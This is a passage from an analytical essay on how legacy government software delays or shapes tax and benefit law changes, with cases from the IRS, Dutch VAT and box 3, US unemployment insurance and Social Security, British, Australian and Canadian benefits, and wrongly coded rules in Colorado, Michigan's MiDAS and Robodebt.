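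Technical trouble explains only part of the delay. In 2022 the IRS suspended two projects essential to replacing the Individual Master File (IMF) so that it could move staff to other work, and GAO's *IRS Needs to Complete Modernization Plans and Fully Address Cloud Computing Requirements* describes the 2030 date as "now unknown". According to the Congressional Research Service, the suspensions freed $400 million to clear a backlog of paper returns and letters left by the pandemic. With millions of pieces of mail unopened, any tax agency would probably have made the same choice.

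Money was less of a problem later. By September 2024 the IRS had spent $2 billion modernising the Individual Master File and planned to finish in fiscal year 2028, according to GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025). Six months later it paused all 23 of its modernisation programmes to reconsider its priorities, and in June 2025 it showed GAO a draft plan to replace them with nine initiatives.

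After the pause, the IRS kept 2028 as its target for modernisation but changed what the work involved. Michael Faulkender, acting head of the IRS for part of 2025, said in January 2026 that the plan was to finish by 2028. "For 35 years, the IRS was five years away from its IT modernization," he joked, as quoted in The Tax Adviser's *IRS IT overhaul set to finish by 2028, former official says*. He also said that the agency had shifted from rewriting old code to linking its systems together, and that it didn't need to update code that worked. Under that approach, the IRS could declare the modernisation complete in 2028 while still running the assembly code every night.

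### The trial of the Java engine

The IRS came closest to replacing the core of the IMF with the Individual Tax Processing Engine project, which began in April 2016. It covered the IMF's two most complex programs, which post transactions, settle accounts and analyse them. Programmers rewrote both in Java.

The new engine had to give the same outputs as the old one, a requirement called functional equivalence. TIGTA's *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024) describes how the IRS tested this by comparing the output of the assembly programs with that of the Java programs. Some differences came from mistakes in the Java code. Others came from faulty logic or inconsistent data in the Individual Master File (IMF) itself, including formatting oddities that were harmless in daily use but stopped the outputs from matching. The IRS accepted the remaining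 differences after checking that they would not harm other systems.

The engine also had to finish within three hours, but in October 2023 it was taking 4.6 hours. The team increased the number of mainframe partitions it ran on from two to four, and it then met the target consistently.

The outputs were harder to get right. The IRS had wanted the engine to complete 38 processing cycles without a defect before the agency began running it alongside the IMF in April 2024. By September 2023 the team could see that it would miss this target. In November the chief information officer agreed to start the parallel run on time and fix defects along the way, aiming to switch over in January 2025. Under that schedule the engine would have gone through its first filing-season peak as the live system, with staff keeping the IMF ready in case the engine failed.

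In September 2024 the commissioner, Danny Werfel, decided to keep the old system for the 2025 season "out of an abundance of caution", as Nextgov/FCW's *IRS will stick with legacy processing system for the upcoming tax season* (2024) reports. The new plan was to run both systems through another season and switch in the summer of 2025. The delay would cost up to 70 million dollars, according to Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024), which looks like a reasonable price for avoiding a mistake in tens of millions of refunds. The pause of March 2025 came before the planned switch.

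If the switch had gone ahead, no taxpayer should have noticed, because the project was meant to keep every tax rule the same while making the code easier to maintain.

### The IMF in 2026

In its May 2026 assessment, the IRS still calls the Individual Master File (IMF) a core tax processing system. In response to a question on the form about what has changed since the previous assessment, the IRS wrote that the previous assessment was expiring and that the audit logs now hold different information.

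The assessment lists 37 interfaces through which the IMF exchanges data, 31 with other IRS systems and six with other federal bodies, including the Census Bureau, GAO and the Treasury office that makes federal payments. The IMF sends data through 33 of the 37. One interface is with CADE 2, which was meant to replace the IMF and now reads its files. Some entries are minor, such as a tool that collects security logs, so the total is a rough measure of how much depends on the IMF.

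### How fast a new tax law reaches the old programs

Despite these old programs, Congress has kept changing what Americans pay. The pandemic relief payments are the fastest example. The CARES Act, which ordered the first round of up to $1,200 per adult, became law on 27 March 2020, and the first deposits reached bank accounts 15 days later, on 11 April. A second act, with payments of up to $600, became law on 27 December 2020, and the IRS began sending the money two days later.

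We would expect the first round to take 15 days and the second only two if the first needed a structural rule and the second mainly needed new parameters. In March programmers had to create a new payment with its own formula for income and children. In December they could reuse most of it with a different amount.

Two days is still an extreme case, because Congress had debated the second round for months and the IRS could prepare before the vote. The law also suited the agency's records, since eligibility depended on income for a whole year, taken from a return that most people had already filed. People who had filed no return had to give their details on a web page, and many waited much longer. If Congress had tied the payments to income in the previous month, the IRS would have had no data to calculate them from. The Individual Master File didn't delay this law, but the data in it and in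 similar systems limited which laws could be carried out within a fortnight.

Acting quickly also delayed the old system's replacement, CADE 2. The IRS moved staff from CADE 2 to its pandemic work, which set back key parts of the replacement by seven months, according to GAO's 2021 review. The old system's ability to take on an urgent new rule therefore helped keep it in use.

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax law signed on 4 July 2025, is a better guide to ordinary conditions because it changed many rules at once and the IRS had a fixed date to meet. The filing season for 2025 returns opened 206 days later, on 26 January 2026. In *Written testimony of the Honorable Frank J. Bisignano*, submitted to the Senate that April, Bisignano (2026) reported that more than 45 per cent of filers had used one of the new deductions. Bisignano runs the IRS and was defending its record, but use on that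 scale would be hard to explain if the systems couldn't accept the claims.

The law mixed the two kinds of rule. It raised the maximum child tax credit from 2,000 to 2,200 dollars per child, which is a parameter change. It also created deductions for tips and overtime pay, which are structural changes because they require the IRS to separate kinds of income it had taxed together. The form on which American employers report wages had no field for the extra part of overtime pay, and the IRS left the form unchanged for 2025, so many workers had to calculate the deduction from their payslips. The IRS added the new fields to the 2026 form, so the data needed to check the deduction arrived a year after workers could first claim it, in the 2026 filing season.

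TIGTA's *Interim Results of the 2026 Filing Season* (2026) gives some independent evidence of how well the changes worked. Auditors selected six new or modified rules that the IRS uses to reject faulty electronic returns, covering the child tax credit, the deduction for state and local taxes and the adoption credit, and found that all six worked as intended. The IRS applies these rules when a return arrives, before it posts anything to the IMF, so the test is better evidence about the screening of returns than about the accounts in the IMF. TIGTA was reviewing the deductions for tips and overtime separately.

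Programmers did not finish the code for processing paper returns until mid-February, about three weeks after the filing season opened, and managers blamed this for a growing backlog. By the end of February 630,000 paper returns were waiting, against 330,000 a year earlier. The IRS had also filled only 42 per cent of the approved posts in the department that processes returns, which probably added to the backlog. About 99 per cent of the returns received by then were electronic. The revision delay was under seven months for most filers, nearly all of it before anyone could file, and about seven and a half months for the few who used paper.

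The IRS also makes smaller changes every year, adjusting tax brackets and many other amounts for inflation. Bisignano told the Senate that the agency had updated more than 700 forms, instructions and publications for the 2026 season, and that new legislation affected only about 160 of them. TIGTA had warned in January 2026 that the department responsible for these yearly updates was losing staff. If the updates start to arrive late, a shortage of people who understand the code is at least as likely a cause as the code's age.

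The IMF's age is poor evidence that its rules are hard to change, as this record shows. The design is around sixty years old and its replacement is more than two decades late, yet Congress can add a deduction in half a year and a payment in two weeks. Programmers can add each new rule quickly because they put it beside the old ones, but this leaves more to untangle for whoever eventually has to replace them all. Faulkender said that whenever Congress created a new programme within the tax code, the IRS built another separate system for it, so an employee answering a question about a complex return may have to piece the answer together from about 18 systems.

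### The Dutch VAT system

The Dutch coalition that took office in January 2022 wanted to cut value added tax (VAT), which shops add to their prices, from 9 per cent to zero on fruit and vegetables. That year the government said that the tax office's old VAT system couldn't handle the change, and that a new VAT rate would have to wait until 2027 or later.

The same system handled other changes. The lower VAT rate rose from 6 to 9 per cent in January 2019. Solar panels on homes moved to a zero rate in January 2023, during the argument about vegetables, and hotel stays moved from 9 to 21 per cent in January 2026. The first change altered a number, and the other two moved a product from one existing rate to another. Businesses make most of the adjustments in such cases, since they calculate the VAT on their own sales and send the tax office the totals. Adding another rate alongside the existing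 ones is harder because it changes the VAT return and the records behind it.

Fruit and vegetables are an awkward case, because a zero rate already existed. The change resembles the one for solar panels, but it would have affected every supermarket and market stall in the country. Many greengrocers would have stopped paying VAT and started claiming it back on their rent and equipment, giving the tax office far more refunds to check. Someone would also have had to define which products count as vegetables, including mixed ones such as a bag of cut salad with dressing. Software may well have been enough to stop the plan in 2022, but even with better software, politicians would still have had to settle that definition and decide whether to accept the lost revenue.

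The government fell in July 2023 without enacting the cut. A list of revision delays leaves out abandoned proposals like this one.

The replacement VAT system has since been delayed for a different reason. In March 2025 the tax office gave the contract to an American company, Fast Enterprises. Critics feared that the US government could obtain Dutch taxpayers' data or press the company to switch the system off. In June 2026 the junior finance minister, Eelco Eerenberg, announced that the tax office would run the software on its own servers with its own staff, as DutchNews' *Tax office delays new VAT system to take control from US firms* reports. The tax office would also control how updates are installed, and it took legal steps to secure access to the source code. Cancelling the contract would have cost about 200 million euros.

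As a result, the part of the system that handles VAT refunds missed its start date of 1 July 2026. The main switch, for domestic VAT, was still planned for July 2027 "for now". This delay came from a decision about who should control the servers, not from old code or any difficulty in expressing VAT law in a program. But because a new VAT rate has to wait for the new system, a dispute about American technology can now delay a decision about Dutch tax.

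### Box 3: a court ruling and a moving date

The longest Dutch delay concerns the tax on savings and investments, which people declare in "box 3" of their return. For years the tax office assumed a rate of return on a person's wealth and taxed the assumed return instead of the actual one. Savers could therefore pay tax on income they had never received, and investors paid even when they made a loss. On 24 December 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that this violated the European Convention on Human Rights.

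The government planned to tax actual returns from 2025, then postponed the start to 2026, then 2027, then 2028. In September 2026 Eerenberg looked set to withdraw the bill from the Senate to answer objections from opposition parties, making a start before 2029 unlikely, according to DutchNews' *Cabinet set to postpone asset tax reform again to 2029* (2026). A 2029 start would come four years after the original target and just over seven years after the ruling.

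The last year of the delay, from 2028 to 2029, is due to a political disagreement rather than to software. Right-wing opposition parties want to tax gains only when people sell an asset, while the bill would also tax gains on some assets that people still hold.

The three years from 2025 to 2028 are harder to divide. Taxing actual returns is a structural change, like the switch from monthly to weekly income in the invented benefit office. The tax office had always needed to know what people owned on 1 January. Now it would also need their interest, dividends, rent and changes in value over the whole year, and some of this would come from banks that had to alter their own systems. Building this takes time, and some of the specialists it required were also needed to recalculate old bills and handle repayments after the ruling. But the bill reached parliament only in May 2025, so even perfect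 software couldn't have met the first target date of January 2025. The software therefore accounts for between zero and three of the four years of delay, and the late bill suggests that the figure is well below three.

The tax office changed its calculations much sooner than these dates imply. From January 2023, about a year after the ruling, an interim law set separate assumed rates for savings, investments and debts, updated every year. The law kept the structure of the old tax and changed its parameters, using categories that people already declared. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that this approach was still unlawful for anyone whose actual return was lower than the assumed one. By July 2025, about 13 months later, the tax office had a form for reporting actual returns and accepted them from those people if they chose to use it.

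Savers who earned less than the assumed return can claim money back, while those who earned more pay nothing extra. DutchNews puts the cost to the treasury at about 2 billion euros a year, so ministers have a good reason to want the permanent system quickly. But a tax on a full year's returns has to begin on 1 January, so a delay of a few months in the Senate can postpone it by a whole year, even if the programs are ready.

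## Benefit systems: when software limits what a government can pay

Most people settle their income tax once a year, which gives a tax agency months to change its programs. But benefit offices pay people every week or month, and governments often want to change those payments during a recession or a burst of inflation, when the offices are short of staff and time. A minister who hears that the right change will take six months may choose a worse one that takes six weeks, so old software can affect what the law says as well as when it takes effect.

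### The flat $600

In the United States, each state runs its own unemployment insurance under federal oversight, with its own formula and computers. Most states replace about half of a worker's previous wages, up to a weekly maximum that ranged from $235 in Mississippi to $823 in Massachusetts, according to the Senate Republican Policy Committee's *Helping Unemployed Americans* (2020). When businesses closed in March 2020, many members of Congress wanted to replace a larger share of wages. Instead, the CARES Act of 27 March added $600 a week to every claimant's benefit, regardless of past earnings.

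The $600 figure came from the gap between what people on unemployment benefits in 2019 had earned, about $970 a week on average, and what they received, about $370 (CNN, 2020). For anyone other than the average claimant, it could be much more or less than the income they had lost. The table shows three workers in an invented state that replaces half of wages up to $450 a week.

| Earlier weekly wage | State benefit | Benefit plus $600 | Supplement needed to reach 70% of wages |
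|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $200 | $800 (200% of wages) | $80 |
| $970 | $450 | $1,050 (108%) | $229 |
| $1,600 | $450 | $1,050 (66%) | $670 |

To pay the flat sum, a program only has to check that somebody is due a benefit this week. For the supplement in the last column, it has to look up the person's earlier wage, take 70 per cent, subtract the state benefit, and repeat this whenever the benefit changes, for example because the person has found a few hours of work.

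RAND's *Is the U.S. Stuck with a Fixed Add-On for Unemployment?* (2020) points out that states already calculate each applicant's average weekly wage and could easily take 85 per cent of it. The hard part was fitting the result into dozens of different payment programs, and testing them, while millions of new claims arrived. States also had no wage to start from for some people, because the CARES Act opened benefits to self-employed and gig workers, whose earnings mostly don't appear in the wage records that employers send to the state.

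During the debate on the act, 47 Republican senators voted to cap benefits at a person's earlier earnings. According to the Republican committee, states said they would need six to eight months to set up their systems for the cap. In July, the states gave a lower estimate for a related rule, which would have paid a percentage of former wages. *Republican Unemployment Plan Could Take Five Months to Execute* cited a memo by the state agencies saying that most states would need eight to 20 weeks after receiving federal guidance to start these payments. Both estimates came from the agencies that would have had to do the work, which had reason to allow themselves plenty of time. Congress never passed such a rule, so nobody found out how long it would have taken.

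There is good evidence that legislators believed the estimates. The Republican committee attributes the flat payment to the states' computers. An adviser to Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic speaker of the House, gave the same reason when the economist Michael Navarrete interviewed the adviser for a study of these systems. The two parties agreed on little else about the supplement.

The software explains why the supplement was flat, but not why it was $600, since a flat $300 would have been just as easy to program. CNN pointed out that a few high earners pull up an average wage, so the gap between a typical claimant's benefits and earlier pay was smaller than $600. University of Chicago researchers estimated that 68 per cent of eligible workers would receive more than they had lost, and that the median worker would get 134 per cent of earlier pay. House Democrats later voted to keep the $600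 until January 2021, so some supporters wanted the larger sum for its own sake.

By the summer, new proposals were making allowances for the states' slow computers. Under the Senate Republicans' plan, described in *Summary of UI Provisions in the HEALS Act (2020)*, the supplement would be a flat $200 in August and September, then change to 70 per cent of lost wages in October. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020) suggested a flat payment for up to three months in any state that could not reprogram in time. Congress passed neither. In most states the $600 ended on 25 July, and the president ordered a new supplement on 8 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2020). The new supplement was also flat, usually $300 a week. The wage-based supplement never became law, so, like the Dutch plan for untaxed vegetables, it has no revision delay.

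### What COBOL cost in 2020

Every state once used COBOL to pay unemployment benefits. By 2020, 22 had stopped and 28 had not, which gave economists a rough natural experiment. Navarrete (2026), in *COBOLing Together UI Benefits*, compared spending on credit and debit cards in the two groups from February to December 2020, using data that cover about a tenth of American card spending. The method is called difference-in-differences:

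effect = (change in spending in COBOL states) − (change in spending in other states)

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as the first shock of the pandemic. The remaining difference measures the effect of old benefit systems only if spending in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

Spending fell by 4.1 percentage points more in the COBOL states. But these states also leaned more Democratic, and phone location data showed that people there stayed at home more, which would have reduced their spending however quickly the benefits came. After Navarrete allowed for each state's Republican vote share in 2016, the gap shrank to 2.8 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.3 to 5.3. Further controls reduced it to 2.4. Navarrete also picked 28 states at random to label as COBOL states, and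 repeated this a thousand times to see how often chance alone would produce a gap this large. The result was significant only at the 10 per cent level, which is weaker than the usual 5 per cent standard.

Navarrete converts the 2.8 points into a loss of at least $40 billion between April and July 2020. Replacing the old systems in all 28 states would have cost less than $500 million if each state had paid what Wisconsin's contractor proposed. Even at several times that price, replacement would have cost far less than the loss, provided that the old systems caused it.

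There is reason to doubt that slow payments caused the whole drop in card spending in the COBOL states. Card purchases make up about half of consumer spending, so a 2.8-point drop in them is about 1.4 per cent of the total. Navarrete cites an estimate by Ganong and colleagues that the entire $600 supplement raised total consumer spending by 2.7 per cent. If slow payments caused the whole drop, they reduced spending by about half as much as the supplement raised it. Yet the share of first payments that arrived more than 70 days late was only 2.1 points higher in those states, and the average across all states was nearly 19 per cent in the second half of the year.

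The 2.1 points don't capture all the damage. They leave out people who gave up on applying and the days people spent trying to get a claim accepted by a crashing website. When claimants spend less, other people also lose income. *The Impact of Government Transfer Payment Frequency on Consumption*, by Gelman, Orlando and Patki, found that people waiting for unemployment benefits cut their spending by about half of the income they were missing, so delays certainly hurt. Still, it is hard to get from 2.1 points to 1.4 per cent of all consumer spending. If late benefits were the main cause, we would also expect a clear effect among the poorest quarter of households, but Navarrete's estimate for them is 1.4 points and can't be distinguished from zero. The margin of error for the 2.1 points is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats successive months in the same state as independent.

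COBOL itself may not have been to blame. Before the pandemic, the COBOL states had a smaller share of very late payments than the others, so the old programs handled ordinary work well. They struggled when claims surged and the rules changed at the same time. Navarrete treats COBOL as a sign of an old system, and says that states using it may also have had websites that were harder to use, no version for phones, or ageing mainframes. Florida replaced its system in 2013, but the new website still collapsed in 2020.

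Wisconsin illustrates how these problems combined. Its benefit system had about 8.6 million lines of code, which programmers had been extending for 50 years. In 2020 the system rejected more than 250,000 claims, compared with 50,000 to 100,000 in earlier years, and a person had to review each rejected claim. The unit that reviewed them grew from 16 people to 140. In June the state was still working through claims from March. Better software would have rejected fewer claims, but having 140 trained reviewers ready in March would also have let the state pay claims sooner.

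The states have since sped up. In October 2025, 31 of the 53 members counted by NASWA, the association of the state agencies, had a modernised benefit system in use, 14 were developing one, five were buying one and three were still planning, according to its *UI ITSC Annual Report 2025* (2026). Some of these members are not states. Five of the 31 systems had gone live in the previous 12 months, at the start of which 27 members had yet to modernise. That is a replacement rate of about 20 per cent a year, more than twice the 8.5 per cent for federal systems, although with so few replacements the true rate could be between about 6 and 46 per cent.

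A modernised system can need replacing again quite soon. When GAO looked at eight states in February 2023, six were replacing systems between seven and about 50 years old. The Century Foundation found that many states paid more promptly after they modernised, but a new system does not guarantee faster payment.

### Social Security's 60 million lines

The Social Security Administration pays pensions and disability benefits to nearly 70 million Americans. In 2016 its inspector general's office told Congress that the agency had more than 60 million lines of COBOL, a figure two Democratic senators repeated in a letter to the agency's commissioner (Warren and Wyden, 2025). That is about seven times the size of Wisconsin's whole benefit system. But size alone doesn't make software troublesome, and none of the 11 systems that GAO picked as the most critical in 2025 belongs to Social Security.

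In 2017 the Social Security Administration began moving off COBOL and expected to take five years. It stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, according to heise online's *DOGE apparently wants to replace COBOL at the US Social Security Fund*. Warren and Wyden instead describe a steady replacement of old systems over the same years, under a plan the agency last updated in 2024. Both accounts could be true if programmers kept replacing smaller systems but left the central payment programs as they were.

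In March 2025 a much faster plan became public. Kelly reported in *DOGE Plans to Rebuild SSA Codebase in Months, Risking Benefits and System Collapse* that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group that Elon Musk led for the Trump administration, was putting together a team to move all of the agency's systems off COBOL within months, apparently using AI to translate the code. Warren and Wyden pointed out that if only 0.1 per cent of payments went wrong, almost 70,000 people would lose money that many of them live on. Testing to such a strict standard takes up much of the schedule, even if the new code can be written quickly.

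Months passed without the new system. Hager interviewed dozens of insiders and the agency's former acting head for *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* (2025), and reported that DOGE had ignored upgrades the agency urgently needed while looking for fraud. In January 2026, the SSA inspector general's *SSA Major Management and Performance Challenges in Fiscal Year 2025* still listed modernising technology among the agency's main challenges. By then the agency was talking about modernising over several years.

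The slower plan also delays changes that auditors had recommended. Many of those involving the agency's computers remained open in February 2026. In its *FY27 Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act Report*, the Social Security Administration says it will make such changes as part of the new systems "rather than incorporating them into our old systems". This avoids doing the work twice, but a fix that might take a few months in COBOL has to wait for a project that has already stalled once. The delay comes from the agency's decision not to change the old code, rather than from the code itself.

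GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, the agency had carried out none of the three recommendations that GAO had given priority a year earlier. The report also lists the management of technology spending among the areas needing attention. The agency's service has still improved, by its own figures. In October it reported in *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History* (2026) that callers to its national number waited 5.6 minutes on average, down from 28 two years before, and that its website no longer went offline for 29 hours a week. These figures suggest that a benefit office can become much easier to deal with well before it replaces its COBOL.

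### Britain, Australia and Canada

Britain closed its older benefits and their software together. Australia spent heavily on a replacement but kept the old system. Canada moved a pension to new software and left the pension's rules mostly intact.

British benefits rose by 3.1 per cent in April 2022, based on inflation the previous September. By then prices were rising by 9 per cent a year. In May the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, said that the government couldn't simply raise benefits again, because many of the systems could change their rates only once a year. On 26 May he announced a payment of £650 for each of about 8 million households on means-tested benefits, in two parts, starting on 14 July. The payments cost just over £5 billion, and a single person received the same amount as a family of five.

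Sunak's explanation partly fits what happened two years earlier. On 20 March 2020 the government announced an extra £20 a week for people on Universal Credit, a newer benefit with newer software, and the increase took effect 17 days later. Working tax credit, an older benefit, went up on the same day, when its yearly rate change was due anyway. People on other older benefits, such as Employment and Support Allowance, did not get the extra money. Ministers said those systems would take months to change. But the extra £20 lasted for 18 months, through another yearly rate change in April 2021. By then the software could have paid it to everyone, so continuing to exclude people on those older benefits was a choice about money.

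Universal Credit has since replaced almost all of the older working-age benefits. The government launched it in 2013 and expected to finish the rollout in 2017. The government ended tax credits in April 2025 and planned to move the last large group of claimants by March 2026. In 2024, the National Audit Office put the cost of introducing Universal Credit at about £2.9 billion. Since claimants moved to a different benefit, the new programs didn't have to reproduce the old results, and many old rules ended with the software. But Universal Credit brought its own structural rule, which counts income by the month, so someone paid every four weeks occasionally has two paydays in one period and gets a much smaller benefit.

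Australia pays most of its benefits through a computer system from 1983. In 2015 the government began a replacement programme that lasted seven years and cost about A$1.5 billion. One part of it, the Entitlement Calculation Engine, was supposed to take over calculating each person's payment. The government spent about A$191 million on the engine and abandoned it in 2023, before it had taken over the main welfare payments.

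The 1983 system had meanwhile handled two large changes. On 23 March 2020 the Australian parliament approved a supplement of A$550 a fortnight for people on unemployment and several other benefits, and payments began on 27 April. This was the easy kind of change because the supplement was another flat sum. The second change was structural. Until December 2020, claimants had to report wages for the fortnight in which they *earned* them, which often meant working out the figure from their hours before they had been paid. Under a law from early that year, they now report wages when they *receive* them. Changing the period to which income belongs is close to the hardest case in the invented benefit office, yet it took about nine months in a system that was 37 years old.

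Canada's Old Age Security pension goes to more than 7 million people and ran on software that was about 60 years old. In 2017 the government estimated that moving this pension and two other benefits to a new platform would cost C$1.75 billion. By 2022 the estimate was C$2.5 billion, according to the auditor general, and later estimates were higher. The government moved the first group of pensioners to the new platform in June 2023 and finished in March 2025.

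Here too, the government had recently added a new rule to its old software. In June 2021 parliament approved a 10 per cent increase for pensioners aged 75 and over, starting in July 2022. To cover the wait, the government sent each of them C$500 in August 2021. It may have chosen the late start as much to save money as to allow time for programming.

### The Social Security Fairness Act

The Social Security Administration also made a large change to its old software much sooner than it had forecast. On 5 January 2025 President Biden signed the Social Security Fairness Act, which abolished two rules for people who also had a pension from a job not covered by Social Security, such as many teachers and police officers. The rules dated from 1977 and 1983.

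Social Security normally pays 90 per cent of the first part of a person's average monthly earnings ($1,174 in 2024) and smaller percentages of the rest. For people with an outside pension, the 1983 rule could reduce that 90 per cent to as little as 40, a loss of up to $587 a month. The 1977 rule cut the benefit of a husband, wife or surviving spouse by two-thirds of that person's own government pension, so a monthly pension of $1,500 reduced the benefit by $1,000. The act ended both cuts as of January 2024, a year before it became law, so the agency owed millions of people back payments.

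The agency first said it might need more than a year to adjust all the benefits and pay the arrears. On 25 February, 51 days after the signing, it announced that it was starting to pay. Most people received their higher monthly benefit in April. On 7 July, six months after the signing, the agency said it had sent 3.1 million payments worth 17 billion dollars, five months ahead of schedule.

The agency could move this quickly largely because programmers only had to make the software stop applying two exceptions. The program could then treat these people by the ordinary rules it already used for everyone else, with no new formula or information. Staff still worked through the complicated cases by hand. People who had never applied for a spouse's benefit, because the old rule would have reduced it to nothing, had to send in a claim before the agency could pay them.

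If agencies tend to overestimate how long rule changes take, as in this forecast, legislators may sometimes settle for a cruder law than they need to. Congress relied on such estimates in 2020, when it chose a flat payment partly because states said that anything more precise would take six to eight months. One forecast can't establish a tendency to overestimate, and deleting a rule is much easier than adding a wage formula in 50 states. The IRS made the opposite error, expecting for decades to replace its old system far sooner than it could. We might expect both errors, because an agency wins funding by promising a replacement too soon but gets the blame for late payments if it promises a rule change too soon.

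### Revision delays compared

The table counts from the day a law passed or took effect by signature, or from the announcement where ministers acted first.

| Change | Decided | First applied | Revision delay | Worked around? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: flat $600 a week | 27 March 2020 | April 2020 | A few weeks | This was the cruder policy; staff also handled many claims by hand |
| US: supplement based on past wages | Never enacted | Never | None to measure; states estimated 8–20 weeks, or 6–8 months for a cap | Yes, by flat payments |
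| Britain: £20 a week on Universal Credit | 20 March 2020 | 6 April 2020 | 17 days | No |
| Britain: second rise in older benefits in 2022 | Never adopted | Never | None to measure | Yes, by a flat £650, first paid after 49 days |
| Australia: A$550 a fortnight | 23 March 2020 | 27 April 2020 | 35 days | No, though the policy was itself a flat sum |
| Australia: wages counted when received | Early 2020 | December 2020 | About 9 months | No |
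| Canada: 10% more from age 75 | June 2021 | July 2022 | About 13 months, as the law specified | Yes, by a flat C$500 in the meantime |
| US: Social Security Fairness Act | 5 January 2025 | From 25 February 2025 | 51 days to the first payments, 6 months for most of the work | Partly, by hand in complicated cases |

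## Legal errors and social judgements held in code

Most of the delays described so far began when a legislature, court or minister decided to change a rule. But programmers sometimes code a rule that was never lawful. The most informative period in such cases starts when officials learn of the fault, because if the program stays the same after that, they either can't correct it or don't want to. The same approach works for lawful rules that many people have come to think wrong, such as a formula that gives Black patients a different kidney result from everyone else.

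### Colorado's 900 wrong rules

In September 2004 Colorado moved food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and other benefits onto a new computer system, after a pilot of only 20 days in a few counties. Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008), a law article on automated government, reports that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system by April 2007. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions, some of them too generous.

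The state listed its corrections in dated release notes, which Citron cites. The last column below assumes that each rule had been in the software since September 2004, although programmers may have added some later.

| Wrong rule | Corrected | Longest possible life |
|---|---|---|
| No Medicaid for pregnant women "not in an approved facility" | February 2005 | 5 months |
| No food stamps for people with a "permanent disability" | February 2005 | 6 months |
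| No allowance for phone bills in food stamp claims | April 2005 | 8 months |
| Food stamps for students working too few hours to qualify | July 2005 | 11 months |
| No Medicaid for a child's relatives if the child had it | December 2006 | 27 months |
| No food stamps for people with past drug problems | February 2007 | 29 months |
| Income and asset limits for patients with breast or cervical cancer | March 2007 | 30 months |

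All seven rules were in the same software, and the release notes covered its decision tables, which are usually among the easier parts of a system to edit. The number of errors probably explains more of the delay than the difficulty of editing the tables. If programmers corrected all 900 in those 31 months, they fixed nearly 30 a month while the rest waited. They don't seem to have started with the most harmful ones. The *Denver Post* reported the cancer rule in May 2005, but programmers didn't correct it until 22 months later, although they fixed the rule that was too generous to students in July 2005.

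Caseworkers typed in false information to make the program give the right answer, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds. This helped some claimants but left false data in their records. Staff were also supposed to review the computer's decisions before issuing them, but this evidently did not catch most of the errors. Citron attributes this to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's answer instead of looking for evidence against it. The state spent heavily on repairs under pressure from a class action, press reports and a federal demand for the return of more than $10 million in overpaid food stamps.

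Other states made similar mistakes. Florida's online application had no option for a relative claiming on a child's behalf, although state law allowed such claims. People could apply only through that form, so staff couldn't overrule it. The state agreed to change the form when it settled a lawsuit. Calo and Citron say in *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) that programmers put wrong rules into benefit systems mostly by mistake or inattention.

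### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency replaced a 30-year-old mainframe with a system called MiDAS, which could accuse people of fraud without staff reviewing the case. Claimants described its logic in their lawsuits. MiDAS took the wages an employer had reported for a quarter, spread them evenly over the 13 weeks, and compared the result with what the claimant had reported for each week. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 a week while claiming benefits. MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, and made a finding of fraud if no answer came within about ten days.

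MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud by August 2015. The state later reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The often quoted error rate of 93 per cent comes from that review, but it doesn't apply to every case. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency was working through about 28,000 more cases and had reversed 47.5 per cent of those it had reviewed that year. If that share held for all 28,000, about 34,000 of the roughly 50,000 reviewed findings, or two in three, would still have been wrong.

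Michigan's penalties were four times the disputed sum, the highest in the country, and the agency collected them by seizing wages and tax refunds. Government Technology reports that officials should have known about a data problem more than a year before August 2015, when they stopped letting MiDAS make fraud findings by itself. The agency wouldn't say whether the problem came from converting the old mainframe's records. If it did, retiring an old system helped cause the errors.

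Officials had some financial incentive not to examine the system closely. A state fund fed mostly by fraud fines grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. This incentive doesn't prove intent, but Steve Gray, a former advocate for claimants who took over the agency in 2019, thought the state had designed the system to keep people off benefits. He told Bridge Michigan that the low share of jobless people receiving benefits was "baked into the system".

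Staff began checking the fraud findings in the run-up to a critical state audit, after claimants had sued and local reporters had covered their cases for months. The agency kept the rest of MiDAS. More than eight years later, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) described the ten-year-old system as "antiquated", and the agency was still waiting for a replacement. The software therefore far outlasted its worst rule, which ended when the agency required a person to approve each finding.

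### Robodebt's average fortnight

Australia made the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. Its benefits depend on fortnightly income, but the tax office records annual income. From 2015, a scheme known as Robodebt compared tax records with benefit records to find supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. If someone couldn't supply payslips to explain a difference, the scheme divided their annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight.

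In a hypothetical scheme, a benefit of A$550 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100. Someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, loses their job, and claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income.

1. The average income is 26,000/26 = A$1,000 a fortnight.
2. On that income, the benefit would fall by 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450.
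3. The person received the full A$550, so the apparent overpayment is A$450 a fortnight.
4. Over 13 fortnights, the "debt" comes to 13 × 450 = A$5,850. The person really owes nothing.

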